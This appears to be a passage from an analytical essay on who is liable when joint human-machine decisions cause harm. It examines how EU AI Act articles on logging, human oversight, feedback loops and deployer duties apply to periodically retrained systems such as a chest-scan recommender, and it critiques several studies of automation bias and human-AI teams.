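Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that two-way communication between people and machines makes it hard to establish which of them made a decision. They write about military teams and propose that liability should depend on the details of the interaction, which is possible only if someone has recorded those details.

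Missing records can leave a victim without compensation. Douer and Meyer explain that in ordinary civil cases, a claimant receives full damages if they show that a cause is more probable than the alternative, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that liability for a bank's unjustified refusals depended on where the rule came from. An applicant shows a 45% chance that it came from the developer's software and a 45% chance that it came from the bank's officers. There is a 90% chance that one of the two is the source, but neither reaches 50% alone, so the applicant gets nothing. Some courts divide damages in proportion to each party's contribution, but they would first have to know those contributions.

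The simplest approach is to hold the operator responsible. US aviation rules do this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if the autopilot controls most of the flight. Victims then know whom to pursue, and operators have a reason to stay alert. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom Walker-Munro and Assaad quote, objects that it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they cannot sufficiently control. The objection is stronger when the operator has picked up the machine's errors, because even a careful operator may no longer recognise them as errors.

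The argument for holding the deploying organisation responsible is that it chooses the machine, trains and supervises the staff, and decides how much time they have for each case. The NTSB criticised Uber for decisions of this kind. The organisation is also usually the only party that can record employees' unaided judgements before the machine arrives. If uncertainty about the origin counted against it, it would have a reason to keep those records. However, a small clinic or bank may be unable to inspect a machine it has bought.

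Developers choose the training data and the design, and can correct an error for every customer at once. Schölkopf and Jin's framework holds developers partly responsible when a machine fails to ask for help. But a bank that retrains a purchased machine on its own officers' decisions can introduce a rule that the developer never saw. Holding the developer responsible for that rule would be fair only if the developer controlled the retraining or failed to warn about it.

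The remaining option is liability without proof of fault, which many countries already apply to defective products. The law names a party in advance, such as the deploying organisation, to pay when the joint decision causes harm. That party can insure itself and later try to recover the money from others. The applicant still has to show that the refusal was unjustified and caused a loss, but not whether the person learned the rule from the machine or the machine learned it from the person. The objection is that careful organisations pay as well as careless ones.

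For compensation, this is the strongest of the four positions when the origin is unknown, because the victim usually has the least access to the records. It is a poor basis for punishment, since criminal courts need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was to blame. It also does not help the bank decide whether to correct the software, the training data or its officers' judgement.

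## European rules on feedback loops and human oversight

Liability rules determine who pays after a joint decision causes harm. Lawmakers can also act earlier, by requiring organisations to keep records and look for feedback loops while a machine is in use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes some of these requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and much medical diagnosis. It sets separate duties for providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals and banks, which use it.

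### Logs, oversight, feedback loops and deployers' duties

Article 12 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* limits this to events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

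The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output ("automation bias").

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers feedback loops in systems that "continue to learn" after going on the market. The provider must design such a system to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect its later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that do arise.

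Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Bluenote Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is a risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

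### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, none of these four articles applies yet. They were due to start applying to the first systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive personal data when looking for bias |
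| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

Medical devices fall under the 2028 date, as the National Law Review notes. Software that ranks emergency patients could fall under both dates, because the Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses and such software may also be a medical device. The amendment specifies which assessment procedure these systems must follow, but not which date applies.

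Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late. The Commission must write guidelines on Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26, but the amendment sets no deadline for them. It must also write guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has its own guideline on human oversight.

Two further provisions could weaken the rules for hospitals. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equal protection. It may then limit the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 15 for products covered by those laws. It cannot limit the duties in Article 26, so the hospital's own duties would remain.

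The other provision exempts systems that are on the market before the rules apply, until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. The text does not specify whether training an otherwise unchanged network on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining does not count, a provider that sells a system in July 2028 could retrain it every year without coming under these articles, unless the system is intended for public authorities.

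### Whether yearly retraining counts as learning

Suppose a hospital uses a system that reads chest scans and recommends which patients need follow-up. Doctors see the recommendation and then decide. Each January, the provider retrains the system on the previous year's decisions and releases a new version, which stays the same until the next January.

The rule on feedback loops covers this system only if it "continues to learn", a phrase the Act does not define. According to a passage in the Act's introduction on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring after sale should help to deal with the risks of such systems, but the passage does not describe how they learn. A narrow reading would cover only systems that update themselves during use. Another passage supports this reading by describing adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. On that reading,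 the rule would not cover this system, because each January version is a finished product that does not learn at the hospital.

A broader reading would cover any system that its provider keeps training on data from its use. The article does not require learning to be automatic or constant, and a yearly update can feed a machine's errors back into its training labels as easily as a daily one. In Sühr and colleagues' model, the firm retrained its machines at intervals, and they could still get steadily worse. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a provider could reasonably dispute it.

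The provider would have to look for biased feedback even on the narrow reading. Article 10 requires providers to examine the training data of high-risk systems for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The reading therefore determines whether the provider must design the system to prevent loops or need only check the data for their effects.

Both articles are about bias, but a hospital alarm can be right and still distort its own training data, because staff respond to it and prevent the outcome it predicted. Article 15 mentions "possibly biased outputs", which may not include correct warnings. If that phrase excludes them, a regulator would have to rely on the article's more general requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

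Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 does not specify what they should measure it against. If the provider of the scan system tests each version against decisions that doctors made with the system's help, the declared accuracy could rise while more patients get the wrong diagnosis. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage better methods of measurement. The Commission could recommend testing on scans for which later examinations have confirmed the diagnosis.

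### Planned changes in Europe and the United States

A hospital that retrains the system itself may take on the provider's duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that a deployer can also be a provider under Article 25. A deployer becomes one, for example, by making a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing.

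Article 43 lets providers of systems that "continue to learn" avoid a full reassessment for changes they planned and documented at the first assessment. A provider could therefore cover its yearly retraining by describing it in advance. The rule on feedback loops also uses the phrase "continue to learn", so a provider that relied on this exception would find it hard to argue that the rule did not apply. However, the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so the provider might not need Article 43.

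The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

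The FDA's guidance is more detailed than the European articles because it covers how a manufacturer should collect data, retrain a model and test the result. But it applies to changes in the device, not in the doctors who use it. Regulators in the US and Europe could use these plans to ask where the new labels come from. For the scan system, a plan could require the provider to test every version on cases that doctors had judged without the system's advice.

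### What the logs would show

To tell whether a doctor has learned from the system or only complied with it, the hospital needs the doctor's answer from before the advice appeared. None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to record that answer. The system can log its recommendation and the doctor's final decision, but it can log the doctor's first opinion only if the doctor enters it.

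The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 does require systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, to log the period of use, the data that led to a match and the people who verified it. There is no such list for hospital systems.

A regulator could still argue that some of these records are necessary, because a provider cannot deal with feedback loops without knowing which recommendations the doctors saw before making the decisions that became labels. This is a good argument for logging each recommendation, the version that made it and the final decision. It is a weaker argument for recording the doctor's first answer, because the hospital would have to change how doctors work to collect it.

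Hospitals only have to keep the logs for six months, according to Klarvo, a company that sells compliance software. When the provider retrains the scan system in January, the hospital may already have deleted the logs from before July. To trace an error through three yearly versions, the hospital would need about three years of logs. The patients' medical records would probably still contain the final decisions, but not necessarily the system's recommendations.

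Hospitals may also need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find out whether a loop is harming one group. Since July 2026, the Act has allowed deployers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose as an exception, under strict conditions, but does not require them to. It mentions the case where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The hospital must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It could need the same data again if the bias might return at the next retraining.

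### A lasting change in the doctor

No article expressly covers a lasting change in a doctor's judgement. Article 14 defines automation bias as relying or over-relying on a system's output, which describes following the output. A doctor whose unaided skill has declined, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, can make mistakes when there is no output to follow. The power to override also does little for a doctor who has learned the machine's error, because the wrong recommendation will look right to that doctor.

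Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the legal implications of this requirement. Awareness may help somewhat, since warnings in the tissue experiments seemed to reduce the acquired bias but did not remove it.

Article 26 offers a better basis for protecting doctors' judgement. If a doctor can no longer recognise the system's mistakes, the hospital has arguably not assigned oversight to someone with the necessary competence. But the article does not require the hospital to measure competence, and does not specify whether a doctor must be competent without the machine. To be safe, a hospital could give its doctors a withdrawal test every year, before the new version arrives.

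The AI literacy duty already applies but requires less. Since the 2026 amendment, organisations have only had to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Training that explains how the system works could satisfy this duty without showing whether the system has changed anyone's judgement.

The Commission could close much of this gap without a new law. The amendment requires it to write guidelines on Article 26, and these could recommend that hospitals record doctors' unaided judgements before introducing a system and periodically test the doctors without it afterwards.

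### Decisions that rest on a score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems probably fall outside such rules because a person plays some part in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to assign someone a nominal role. They see the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a person played a role.

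The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

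The ruling depends on how heavily a person relies on a score, which can't be determined only from how often the person and the score agree. A lender could measure reliance by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County bail trial did.

The court's reasoning does not help an applicant whose loan officer has learned the score's rule and now applies it without seeing a score. The officer refuses the same people, but there is no automated decision to challenge. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends beyond credit, for example to a doctor who nearly always accepts a scan system's recommendation.

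### Whether people catch the machine's errors

Rules on human oversight assume that a person will notice what a machine gets wrong. Green (2022), quoted by Wilson and colleagues, calls this "an uninterrogated assumption". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies can also do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies avoid responsibility. The nearest operator may then take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

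*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better.

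Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the meta-analysis does not show this, because its standard of comparison rises as the machine improves. Suppose a machine's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the accuracy of a doctor using it rises from 78% to 85%. The doctor's shortfall against the machine alone grows from two percentage points to five, but more patients get the right answer. In the knapsack experiment, too, people made slightly better joint decisions with better machines.

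The meta-analysis also measures performance, not whether people judge independently of the machine. A doctor who often overrules correct advice is judging independently but lowers the team's accuracy. A doctor who has learned to judge exactly as the machine does will be as accurate as the machine but won't catch any of its errors.

Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". It comes from the control of machines such as remotely operated robots, where a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions back. They argue that a decision system usually has no such return path, so the phrase suggests a degree of control that may not exist. They propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. They call the use of such language to make a system look safer than it is "humanwashing".

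Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a loop when a machine learns from people's feedback, but add that such systems are far from being used in decisions with serious consequences. That claim is too confident if it covers systems that are periodically retrained. Liley and colleagues, for instance, trained the newer version of Scotland's SPARRA score on records that the older version may already have influenced. In such cases, people are in a loop whether or not anyone intended it. But Wilson and colleagues are right that such a loop provides no oversight, since the people who supply the labels may have followed the machine.

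The best contrary evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had also changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

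The staff had information the score did not include, such as what the caller had told them, which probably helped them notice when the score was implausible. The hospital's doctors would have a similar advantage if they examined patients as well as scans. But the errors in the study came from a fault, so staff had no particular reason to make the same ones. The study does not show that staff would notice an error the tool had learned from their own past decisions, or one they had learned from the tool.

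### Separating reviewers' bias from bias in the data

When reviewers treat two groups differently, the cause may be the reviewers or the cases they see. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, ruled out the second explanation in a parole experiment. They took real criminal records from Florida and assigned copies of each history to men and women and to Black and white candidates. Race and sex then had no connection with a candidate's history or with whether the candidate reoffended, so any systematic difference in treatment had to come from the reviewer.

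The 48 participants, none of them experts, made parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with that advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was smaller with the advice than without it, and smallest with the chart. The researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

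However, participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last column of the table shows the average gap expected if people treated both races alike and were right 60% of the time, which is about the accuracy in all three conditions.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap, in points | Gap expected by chance |
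|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant. But chance alone would produce almost the same decline, so the results are not good evidence that the charts reduced bias. They also do not show that participants were biased in the first place.

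The reported improvement in decisions to deny parole, from 45% correct when people worked alone to 63% with the charts, is also doubtful. Half of the candidates reoffended and people working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% figure may reflect how the researchers averaged participants who denied parole rarely or never.

The measure of compliance is easier to interpret. The simulated advice was designed to be right only half the time, so someone who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50% of cases. Participants agreed with it in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the system harder to use with the chart. Article 14 relies on making overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine, but in this study a chart about the machine's bias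 did not detectably reduce participants' reliance on it.

Balanced cases remain a good way to test reviewers if each reviewer judges the same number of cases under each condition. A hospital could show its doctors matched scans with the patients' sex or ethnicity switched, and any consistent difference in their answers would come from the doctors. To find out whether the doctors had learned that difference from the scan system, the hospital would also need their answers to such cases from before it started using the system.
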